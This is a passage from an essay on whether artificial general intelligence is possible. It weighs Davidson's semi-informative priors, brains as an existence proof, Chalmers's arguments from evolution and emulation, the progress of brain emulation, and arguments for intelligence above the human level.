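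The remaining input determines how quickly failures lower the probability of success. Laplace's formula works as if researchers had seen one success and one failure before they began. Davidson calls these imaginary observations virtual successes and virtual failures. If you start with one virtual success and 299 virtual failures, the probability of success is 1/300 on the first trial and 1/(300 + n) after n real failures. With more virtual successes and the same first-trial probability, each real failure matters less. If the probability starts at 1/100, a hundred real failures lower it to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson thinks a hundred failures should lower it further than 1/110, and he favours between half a virtual success and one.

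With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of no AGI in seventy years is

299/300 × 300/301 × … × 368/369 = 299/369 ≈ 81 per cent

About 729 of the 900 histories in which AGI is possible therefore reach the end of 2025 without it, as do all 100 in which it is impossible. AGI is impossible in 100 of these 829 histories, so seventy years of failure have raised the probability that it is impossible from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

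| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI in 70 years, if AGI is possible | Probability of impossibility, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 89% |
| 1/20 | 21% | 34% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 12% |
| 1/1000 | 93% | 10.6% |

The differences come from the middle column. Seventy years of research are a better search than the angler's good net if we use Laplace's 1/2, but a worse one than her torn net if we use 1/1000.

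The record raises the probability of impossibility from 10 per cent to more than 50 only if the figure in the middle column is below one in nine. To accept such a figure, a sceptic must think a well-informed person in 1956 should have been at least 89 per cent sure that AGI, if possible, would exist by the end of 2025. Few sceptics believe this. Many say that intelligence is enormously complicated and that the pioneers were naive to expect quick results. The harder you think AGI would be to build if it were possible, the less its absence after seventy years should raise your probability that it is impossible.

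The record should have lowered the optimists' confidence more. Someone who agreed with Herbert Simon in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years had to explain why the prediction failed. But he could have concluded that AGI was harder than he had thought and still believed it was possible.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

The result depends heavily on the first-trial probability, so the reasons for choosing 1/300 matter. Davidson looked at four reference classes and admitted that the argument from each was fairly weak.

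He gave most weight to the class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and that experts considered feasible. He listed eleven scientific and technological advances, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because a list of famous advances leaves out the failures, he chose a more cautious estimate than the list suggested. His first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 25 per cent chance of success in the first hundred years of effort. A more optimistic assumption about the same class, even odds of success within fifty years, gave him 1/50.

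Inventions that transform work and society are very rare, and AGI would be only one of the possible ones, so he kept his estimate below about 1/130. Researchers were also pursuing many ambitious technologies in 2020. If each had a high annual chance of success, several would probably arrive every decade, which seemed unrealistic. The best data came from mathematics, where the chance that someone settles a notable open conjecture in a given year is about 1/170, but building an AGI may have little in common with proving a theorem. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

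Hindsight may have influenced this calculation. The first-trial probability should be what a sensible person would have said in 1956, but Davidson chose it in 2021, when everyone knew that six decades of research had not produced an AGI. If that knowledge led him to pick a low number, the number already reflects part of the record's effect, and the calculation understates the whole effect. If he had picked 1/20, the sceptic's 10 per cent would have risen to 34 per cent.

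Davidson started with a 20 per cent probability that AGI is impossible and found that a first-trial probability of 1/20 raised it to 52 per cent by 2020, while 1/10 raised it to 67 per cent. He thought increases of that size implausible and counted them as evidence against high first-trial probabilities. A sceptic who already believes that the failures are strong evidence is unlikely to accept this argument, because it assumes that they aren't. The historical comparisons are a better argument, since they don't depend on whether the result seems plausible.

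In the same calculations, raising the first-trial probability can lower the forecast chance of AGI. With an initial probability of 20 per cent that AGI is impossible, raising the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/50 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 6.3 to 7.9 per cent, but raising it further to 1/10 lowers that chance to 5.9 per cent. This happens because the easier AGI would be if it were possible, the more strongly past failure suggests that it is impossible.

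### Davidson's forecast

In 2021 Davidson put the chance of AGI at about 8 per cent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18, and at 20 per cent by 2100, with a range from 5 to 35. He counted a system as AGI only if it matched humans and cost no more than a human doing the same work.

"Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines" finds that the failures so far are not strong evidence for a low probability of AGI by 2036. If each year counts as one trial and the first had a 1/300 chance of success, 64 failures lower the chance for the next year only to 1/364, a fall of less than a fifth. Someone who puts the chance by 2036 at around 1 per cent can't get that figure from the failures alone, and must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take many centuries. The failures matter more to people who expect AGI very soon. Even a first-year chance of 1/50 gives only a 12 per cent chance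 by 2036 after 64 failures.

He also calculated that if there were still no AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 per cent to 4.6 per cent, partly because five of the sixteen years would have passed.

Neither figure is a forecast that anyone should simply adopt now. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much effort and computing power had gone into AI and that there was still no AGI. This person doesn't know that programs have learned to play chess, translate languages or solve Olympiad problems. Davidson left this out because he wanted a starting point to which people could add other evidence. This is a fair test of the argument from past absence, since the sceptic also relies on the bare fact that no AGI has existed.

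### Counting researchers or computation

Treating each calendar year as one trial gives 1957, when a few dozen people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when tens of thousands did. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total years of work that AI researchers had done. He used percentages because he expected diminishing returns, with a thousand extra years of work making much more difference to a new field than to one that has already had a million.

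He chose a first-trial probability for these smaller trials by assuming that his calendar-year estimate was right for a field growing at 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. AI had been growing at about 11 per cent a year, which gives it roughly two and a half times as many trials per year as an ordinary field. Its first 64 years therefore count as about 159 years in an ordinary field, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 per cent. Using calendar years, it is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4 per cent.

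Counting this way partly helps the sceptic, because it also increases the number of past failures. If AI research had grown at 11 per cent throughout, the seventy years to the end of 2025 would count as about 174, and the probability that AGI is impossible would rise from 10 per cent to 15 per cent, instead of to 12 per cent. The change therefore raises both the probability of AGI in the next decade and the probability that nobody can build it, and lowers the probability that AGI is possible but a long way off.

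Davidson's third definition of a trial was a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation ever used to develop an AI system. This gave the highest central estimate, 15 per cent by 2036, because computing was becoming cheaper and companies were spending much more on it. In his cautious scenario, the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. Every tenfold increase in computation contains about 231 such trials, so both chances to succeed and failures have accumulated faster than in that scenario.

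The starting date matters much more when trials come this quickly. In one version with a high first-trial probability and a start in 1956, the probability that artificial general intelligence is impossible rose from 20 per cent to 50 per cent by 2020. In another, Davidson started counting trials only when researchers had enough computation to run something as powerful as a human brain for two weeks. Very few trials had taken place by 2020 on that count, so the probability of impossibility rose only to 22 per cent.

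### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

The most common objection to this method is that building an AGI isn't like taking the same gamble every year. Davidson discusses this objection at length in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report. Another reviewer pointed out that the chance of success would change after each breakthrough, or if a government turned against AI research. He also disliked the use of a single probability, because it can't distinguish a coin you know is fair from one you know nothing about.

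One reader of an online summary made the complaint more harshly. He denied that a "first trial" was clearly defined, let alone that it had a sensible probability, and used the electric light bulb as his example. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without making one. By the early nineteenth century people could make expensive bulbs that soon burned out, and by the century's end success was close to inevitable. In his view, attempts at an invention have almost no chance until the necessary knowledge and materials exist.

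Another reader answered that Thomas Edison had tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments, much like someone buying lottery tickets. The comparison fits Edison's search, but that search was only the last part of a much longer effort, and it makes little sense to assume a constant chance of success for most of that effort.

Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic and tested an alternative in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In that model, the annual chance of success is tiny in the early years, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. But after about fifty years of effort, it was within a factor of two of the annual chance in his simple model. The calculation includes no information about how many steps remain, so after fifty years there might be only one left. He concluded that the results depend mainly on the inputs, and that a reader could ignore the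 idea of trials and treat the model as a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take.

This reply works only if both models give the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years, as Davidson's did. Someone who thinks AGI needs a long series of separate discoveries might reasonably give a lower chance for the whole century, and then the forecasts would differ much more.

The question of impossibility, however, hardly depends on whether a first trial means anything. The calculation needs only the chance that seventy years would pass without an AGI if AGI were possible, which you can estimate without dividing those years into trials. If the reader with the light bulb is right that the early decades had almost no chance of success, then failure in those decades was nearly certain whether or not AGI is possible. His objection counts heavily against the precise forecasts for 2036,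 but it also further weakens the argument from past absence.

### The desk with eight drawers

Failures can make eventual success less likely without making success on the next attempt less likely, though people often assume otherwise. The psychologists Ruma Falk, Abigail Lipson and Clifford Konold (1994) showed this with the example of a search for a lost letter. There is an 80 per cent chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and each drawer is equally likely to hold it. You open the drawers one at a time.

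Each drawer starts with a 10 per cent chance of holding the letter, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the letter is somewhere else. This is the same as having ten equally likely drawers, two of which you can never open. After you have opened n drawers and found them empty, 10 − n are left, and you can open 8 − n of those. So the chance that the letter is in the desk is (8 − n)/(10 − n), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − n).

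| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer makes it less likely that you will find the letter at all, but more likely that the next drawer holds it. After seven empty drawers you will probably not find the letter, but the last drawer is more than three times as likely to hold it as the first one was.

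A sceptic could therefore be right that decades of failure have made AGI less likely ever to arrive, even if someone else is right that next year's chance is higher than ever. They can't both be right under Laplace's rule, because the chance of success on the next trial falls after every failure. With the desk, the chance for the next drawer can rise because the searcher knows how many drawers there are, and so how much searching would settle the matter.

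AI research would resemble the desk if someone knew how much computation would almost certainly be enough for an AGI, assuming one is possible. Davidson considered a speculative limit of about 10^41 operations, his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the total performed by the nervous systems of all the animals in evolutionary history. He put the minimum an AGI could need at about 10^21. The twenty tenfold increases between those figures can stand for twenty drawers.

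Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, and the remaining 90 per cent is spread evenly over 20 drawers, each standing for an amount of computation that might be enough. Each drawer then has a 4.5 per cent chance of containing AGI. If researchers open the first five and find nothing, the chance that AGI is impossible rises to about 13 per cent, and the chance that it is in the next drawer rises to about 5.8 per cent. But if nobody can say how much computation would be enough, there is no last drawer, and the chance for the next one need not rise.

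## The brain as proof that intelligence is possible, and the step to machines

Sceptics can cite the intelligence that already exists, as well as past failures to build it in machines. Every known intelligent thing, whether a crow, an octopus or a person, is a living animal with a brain, so perhaps only biology can produce intelligence. People who think artificial general intelligence is possible conclude from the same animals that matter can think, and that a machine, which is also matter, could too.

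### All the known cases are relatives

The sceptic has billions of cases, but they are far from independent. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec traced the two most intelligent branches of the animal kingdom, the vertebrates and the molluscs, back to one early animal that resembled a hydra and had a primitive net of nerves. Octopuses and people evolved large brains and sharp eyes separately, and an octopus's brain forms a ring around its gullet, but both lineages started with nerve cells. The researcher Carl Shulman makes the same qualification about octopuses, crows and elephants, whose nervous systems share an ancient origin.

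Forty brick houses by the same builder show what that builder uses, but not whether a wooden house can stand. Similarly, the fact that all known brains are made of living tissue doesn't show whether silicon chips could support intelligence. Natural selection can only modify what living things already have, so it could not have produced a brain made of chips.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a page of notes apparently by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", observes that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution."

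People have also had very little time to build intelligent machines. Electronic computers have existed only since the 1940s, while animals have had nerve cells for more than half a billion years.

A sceptic might answer that living tissue has some special property that intelligence requires. That would be a much better argument, but it would depend entirely on evidence for that property, and counting more animals would not strengthen it.

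### What brains prove

The believer's argument has four premises:

1. Brains are physical systems.
2. Brains produce intelligence.
3. Brains produce it through the way their parts are organised, and another material could carry an organisation that does the same work.
4. Engineers can find and build such an organisation.
5. So engineers can build an AGI.

The second premise is about as secure as anything in biology. Strokes, anaesthetics and blows to the head all impair thinking, and how they impair it depends on which part of the brain they affect. The first premise is supported by the fact that physiologists have found nothing in nerve cells that breaks the known laws of physics and chemistry. The existence of brains alone doesn't establish it, because a brain might work together with something non-physical.

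If those two premises are true, human intelligence is physically possible, so no law of nature forbids intelligence as such. We have no comparable proof that perpetual motion is possible. But the existence of brains doesn't prove the third or fourth premise, and those are the ones the sceptic disputes.

AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that a single brain is an incomplete proof of human-level intelligence, because no one brain can do every job that some human brain can do. Perhaps each brain has room for only one career's worth of knowledge. A machine that could take up any career would then have to store far more than a brain does, and might cost far more. The whole human population does show that a physical system can do every job people do. AI Impacts thinks it reasonable to count only the cost of the person who does a given job, and counted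 that way, the population proves that human-level intelligence is possible at human cost.

### Niagara Falls

Something can be physically possible even if people can never make it. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall whose water moves exactly as the water of Niagara Falls did during the last ten minutes. Such a waterfall is physically possible, since that motion has just happened, but people may never be able to produce one on purpose.

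AI Impacts gives two reasons why copying something might be impossible in practice. First, nobody can turn a description such as "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" into instructions for where each bit of water should go. Second, even with instructions, nobody could carry them out, because the smallest error in placing the water would grow until the copy no longer resembled the original.

Its other example is a hash function, a procedure that scrambles any file into a short string of characters. Checking whether a particular file produces a given string is easy, but finding a file that does can take longer than the age of the universe. Knowing that such a file exists doesn't help anyone find it.

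People already produce human brains by having children. But parents start a process that they did not design and cannot redirect to produce some other kind of thinker, so AI Impacts doesn't treat this as proof that people can build a different system with the same abilities. It does think that neither of the obstacles at Niagara applies to machine intelligence. It says little about why, but there is good reason to agree about the second obstacle, which is that a copy of Niagara must match one exact configuration, even though building a waterfall of some kind is easy. Intelligence is possible in an enormous number of configurations, because billions of people have differently wired brains, and each brain changes every day without ceasing to be intelligent.

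The first obstacle is harder to dismiss, since nobody can write down what makes an organisation intelligent. But training can improve an AI system step by step. A program that predicts the next word slightly better than before gets a slightly better score, and the training procedure uses that score to decide how to adjust the program. If the search were instead like reversing a good hash function, where a near miss looks no better than a wild guess, knowing that a solution exists would not help to find it. AI Impacts also points out that existing systems already do many human tasks, such as recognising images and writing, to some standard. It would be surprising if reaching the human standard required methods so different as to be impossible. This is evidence but not proof, because gradual improvement can stop short of the goal.

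### Does the material matter?

The third premise is a version of substrate independence, the claim that a capacity depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Addition is a clear example, since adding machines made from brass gears, telephone relays and transistors all give the same sums. Digestion clearly does depend on what the system is made of, because it consists of particular chemical reactions.

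In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked what physical state a person, a reptile and an octopus would all have to share whenever they were in pain. Their brains are so different that he thought there was probably no such state. He proposed that pain is instead defined by its role, which is that injury causes it and it leads the animal to protect itself. He later wrote that we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different physical states can play the same mental role.

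Being made of cheese would matter in practice, because cheese has no parts that can switch on and off quickly and reliably. Substrate independence doesn't mean that any material will do. The argument for AGI requires only one suitable material besides living tissue.

Later critics found Putnam's evidence weaker than it looked. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that he had used a looser standard for comparing minds than for comparing brains. If an octopus's hunger and a person's hunger count as the same state despite their differences, then by an equally loose standard their brain states may count as the same too. Neuroscientists routinely identify corresponding brain areas in different species. Lawrence Shapiro added that using a different material does not always mean doing something in a different way. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks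 in the same way. He suspected that there may be few really different ways of building a mind like ours.

These criticisms weaken the believer's case somewhat, since they show that no animal is an example of intelligence without nerve cells. They weaken the case for the possibility of AGI much less. If a silicon machine worked exactly as a brain does, Shapiro could deny that it was a second way of realising a mind, but the machine would still work. In addition, Putnam was discussing states such as pain, while an AGI only has to perform cognitive tasks. The claim that performance is substrate independent is weaker than the claim that experience is, and someone can accept the first and reject the second.

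In 1936, Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any step-by-step calculation that any other machine can, given the right program and enough memory and time. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory. So if some calculation would produce intelligent performance, engineers can use chips to carry it out and don't have to find a special material.

Some people doubt that any calculation would be enough to produce intelligence. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec describes critics who see that computers are superb at rote work but poor at understanding, and infer that computation lacks some principle of human thought. He thought these critics overestimated the computers' power. Human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, which alone was enough to overwhelm the machines of his day. Turing's result doesn't settle this dispute, and a calculation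 that is possible with "enough memory and time" may need more of them than any real machine could have.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Moravec's 1976 essay gives the best-known comparison between brains and another existence proof. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, and he thought animal intelligence should give people the same confidence that machines could be intelligent.

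Moravec's reason was that evolution and engineering are both searches in which the number of ways to combine parts grows exponentially with the number of parts, so neither can produce a complicated thing by trying every combination. Both avoid this by building in stages. Cells come before organs and organs before animals, just as engineers assemble a machine from components that already work. He concluded that a device too hard for human technology would be too hard for evolution as well, and that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task."

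This is plausible, but it also assumes that engineers search at least as well as evolution does, and in some fields they still don't. A common gut bacterium can copy itself in about an hour from sugar and a few salts. Nobody has built a machine that can do anything comparable, although bacteria have been doing it for billions of years, which shows that it is possible.

Flight also shows how narrow an existence proof can be. Simon Newcomb knew about birds when he predicted that a flying machine would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Birds proved that a body of a few kilograms could fly, but it took an aeroplane to prove that one of several hundred kilograms could. The Wrights' machine used one thing that birds do, getting lift from air moving past a wing, and left out the flapping, feathers and muscles. Nobody yet knows which features of a brain an intelligent machine would need, as an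 aeroplane needs a wing.

Moravec thought slow computers were what held back machine intelligence. He estimated that they were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He wrote that even a roof shingle will fly with enough power. He expected engineers to be able to close the gap in ten years and reach human equivalence soon afterwards, which did not happen.

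The notes in McCarthy's files reply that, by Moravec's own figures, an existing computer could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, just under two days. Anyone who knew a brute-force method for vision could already have demonstrated it by waiting that long. If nobody could, researchers lacked ideas as well as speed. The writer doubted that the ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power, but still believed that people could program existing computers to reach human-level intelligence.

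The notes also reject Moravec's case for neural networks, because the fact that animals have them proves nothing about which design is best. That logic is correct, but artificial neural networks became the basis of today's most capable systems, so the example of animals was a good hint for researchers.

### Chalmers's argument from evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned these ideas into explicit arguments so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. One of them runs:

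1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AGI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be an AGI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are things that would stop people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution had no intelligence or foresight to begin with. People have both, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster. He considers the objections that evolution might have needed supernatural help, a history too complicated to reproduce, or extraordinary luck. He therefore adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second easier to believe, and anyone who suspects a miracle or a fluke would have to dispute the first.

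Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They point out that even if intelligence was easy for evolution to produce, it takes an extra premise to conclude that it will not be extremely difficult for engineers. Evidence for that premise has to come from the record of engineers, not from evolution. And someone who is confident enough in engineers doesn't need the argument, because she will expect them to solve even problems that would be extremely hard for evolution.

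Foresight gives engineers a large advantage, but evolution had the large advantage of many trials. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Whether foresight makes up for so many trials is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between flying, self-copying and thinking.

### Chalmers's argument from emulation

Chalmers's other argument replaces the search for a new design with a copy of an old one:

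1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be an AGI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be an AGI before long.

He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

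In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers relies mainly on this argument and secondarily on the one from evolution, partly because of the doubts about luck. Emulation also avoids the problem of the hash function, because nobody has to understand why a brain is intelligent in order to copy it, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language she can't read.

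Someone who believes in an immaterial mind would reject the first premise. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that non-physical processes affect the brain in ways nobody could imitate. Some philosophers object to the third premise because they think an emulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, as in the definition of AGI.

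Some critics say that brains do things no computer program could do. Chalmers replies that the machine needn't be an ordinary computer. If brains depend on some unusual quantum process, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same process. This reply preserves the conclusion that an artificial system could be intelligent, but the argument can then no longer rely on universal computation, so engineers would have to find a suitable material.

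The second premise is the easiest to challenge. Chalmers derives it from the claim that a computer can simulate microphysical processes, and therefore any machine, as closely as we like. Most physicists would accept that this is possible in principle, but the amount of computation required is a severe problem for the claim that people will do it within centuries. An exact simulation of quantum particles on an ordinary computer generally needs twice as many numbers for each particle added, even if each particle has only two possible states. Three hundred such particles would require about 2 × 10^90 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, and a brain contains around 10^26 atoms. Emulation is therefore feasible only if a much coarser description, of cells and their connections rather than particles, captures whatever makes a brain intelligent.

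Chalmers expects it to. He guesses that by 2100 people will be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and the way those connections change. He allows another century for any remaining structure inside the cells, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent survey of the field, calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style very well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down. An emulation of her brain would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

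An emulator needs a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome, and recordings of the living brain at work. The survey describes very uneven progress:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | Over 100,000 | Complete adult maps | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
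| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Tiny regions, in hospital patients |

Researchers trying to emulate a human brain are limited less by computing power than by a lack of data on how the simulated neurons should behave. They have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of chips, though with very simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the absence of an emulated human brain is weak evidence that one is impossible.

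In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fruit-fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body, and that it planned to do the same for a mouse within two years. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the brain code Eon released was based on a model published in 2024, and Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body. In September researchers published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons. Programmers soon used the map to play the video game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

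The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how such demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. In most of the demonstrations whose code he could find, the fly's brain did not really turn sensations into movements. A fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had been overtrained on a single song and made little use of what it saw. In other demonstrations, programmers had added a flexible learning program on top of the fly's wiring, and that program could have done the task without the wiring.

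Mineault also explains that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their strength or speed, or the electrical properties of each neuron. The 2024 model filled in the missing details by giving every neuron identical properties and setting the strength of all connections with one adjustable number. Even so, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, whole-brain fly models have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. This gives some support to the view that a brain's abilities depend mostly on its organisation, since these models contain little else.

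The roundworm is less encouraging. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* describes critics who ask how anyone can hope to emulate a larger animal when the worm's wiring has been known since 1986 and there is still no convincing digital worm. Missing measurements are a reasonable explanation so far. But if researchers measured every connection and every neuron in a worm and the copy still didn't behave like one, that would be evidence that cells and connections are too coarse a description. A faithful digital worm or fly would be evidence that this level of detail is enough.

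*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary from the same project as the survey, says that models of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade for at most a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that checking the resulting map by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that checking a map of a human brain at the rate of one past project would take about 300 billion hours, more work than 100,000 people could do in a thousand years. Software is quickly taking over this work, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest methods bring the cost of checking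 down to about the cost of imaging.

None of this makes Chalmers's estimate of centuries look unreasonable. It does show that emulation is a poor basis for expecting AGI soon.

### Repeating evolution on a computer

Shulman and Bostrom also consider imitating evolution more literally, with a genetic algorithm. This is a program that makes many variants of a design, tests them, keeps the best and varies those again. If evolution could produce intelligence without extraordinary luck, a large enough genetic algorithm should be able to do it too, though how large it would need to be remains an open question.

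They started with nervous systems and ignored everything that evolution did before those existed. The world has about 10^19 insects. Giving each of them 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly in their figures, makes 10^24 neurons, and they multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron costs about 1,000 operations for each second of its life. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer must also run a billion times faster than life did:

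10^25 neurons × 10^3 operations per second × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give a range from 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest computer at the time managed 10^16. Ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century of progress at that rate would make the fastest computer almost 10^15 times faster, which is just short of the low end of the range.

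The low end looks too low. Even the least compute-intensive neuron models they mention need about one operation per second, which gives 10^34 rather than 10^31. The high end follows from their figures.

A year at 10^31 operations per second comes to about 3 × 10^38 operations. Even this low-end total is about 600 billion times the largest published estimates for training an AI model, which are about 5 × 10^26 operations. The corrected figure gives a total of 3 × 10^41, which is a thousand times larger and close to Cotra's estimate of 10^41.

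So nobody can build an AGI in the near future by simulating evolution neuron for neuron, even if intelligence was easy to evolve. An argument for AGI that depends on such a simulation fails for now.

But the gap doesn't show that an AGI needs anything like that much computation. Much of evolution, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, had nothing to do with producing intelligence. Mutations that had already proved fatal countless times also kept recurring. In many environments selection doesn't even favor intelligence, because a large brain needs more food and takes longer to mature. An engineer could select for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such inefficiencies might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and that they know of no good way to estimate the reduction. They also left out the computation needed to simulate a world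 for the creatures to live in, which could be small for an abstract puzzle or prohibitive for a realistic planet.

Modern training takes shortcuts that evolution couldn't. It calculates which way to adjust each connection in a network instead of waiting for a helpful mutation, and it uses text written by people, who had already evolved. The resulting systems write software and prove theorems after about a trillionth of the computation in the low-end estimate for repeating evolution, so those skills, at least, didn't require repeating it.

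At the common estimate of 10^18 operations per second, a human brain performs about 6 × 10^26 operations in its first twenty years. That is roughly as many as the largest training runs use, though estimates of the brain's computation vary so much that the close match is a coincidence. A child also begins with a design supplied by evolution, but that design has to fit into the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. Brains therefore prove that a compact starting design and a modest amount of computation can be enough for intelligence. They don't show how much searching it takes to find such a design.

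### Above the human level

Brains prove only that human-level intelligence is possible, because nobody has seen an animal that outperforms the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Showing that a smarter-than-human system is possible requires separate arguments.

AI Impacts argues that human brains are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence. People have little room to improve at some tasks, such as choosing lunch or playing noughts and crosses, which many already play perfectly. But the best human Go players turned out to be well short of what is possible, and most difficult work is probably more like Go. Brains also evolved under constraints that don't apply to machines. They had to run on the food an animal could find, and a baby's head had to fit through its mother's pelvis. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the most intelligent brain that could meet those conditions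 were also the most intelligent system that physics allows.

Hardware gives machines some definite advantages over brains. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at most a few hundred metres per second, and light in a cable is about a million times faster. A computer can also fill a warehouse, and its owner can copy or edit its programs.

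These comparisons alone don't establish greater intelligence. Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, since a poor chess player who thinks faster may still lose. Size doesn't guarantee greater intelligence either. Elephants have an estimated 257 billion neurons, about three times as many as people.

Chalmers relies instead on what he calls extendible methods, ways of producing intelligence that people can easily improve. Having children is not extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible on its own either, since a perfect copy of a human brain is only as intelligent as the original. His preferred argument for AGI therefore supports only human-level intelligence, and he needs another method to go further. Machine learning is a good candidate, because researchers can usually improve a learning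 program or train it for longer. If such a method produced an AGI, it would be odd if every further improvement failed at exactly the human level.

The opposing view is that people may already be near the upper limit of intelligence. Scientific American's *The Erosion of Reality* points out that there is no quantitative theory of intelligence, so nobody knows how intelligence grows with complexity or whether it has a maximum. It may follow an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens, as an animal population does when food runs short.

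A smarter-than-human system could exist even if no mind could reason better than the best human in any field. A machine that matched the judgement of the best surgeon, the best lawyer and the best physicist, and worked a thousand times as fast, would outperform each of them at any task where time matters. Matching all the best specialists is much harder than matching ordinary adults, but each of those abilities is physically possible, because some human already has it.

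## What the evolution of intelligence and a silent universe can show

Chalmers's argument from evolution assumes that intelligence on Earth was not a fluke. We can't establish this just from the fact that intelligence evolved on the one planet we know well, because people could only find themselves on a planet where it had evolved. They would have the same evidence even if it was a fluke.

This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers can only observe situations that contain observers. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs for intelligence are so rare that it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. In both scenarios, every species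 intelligent enough to ask how easily intelligence evolves will find that it evolved in its own past.

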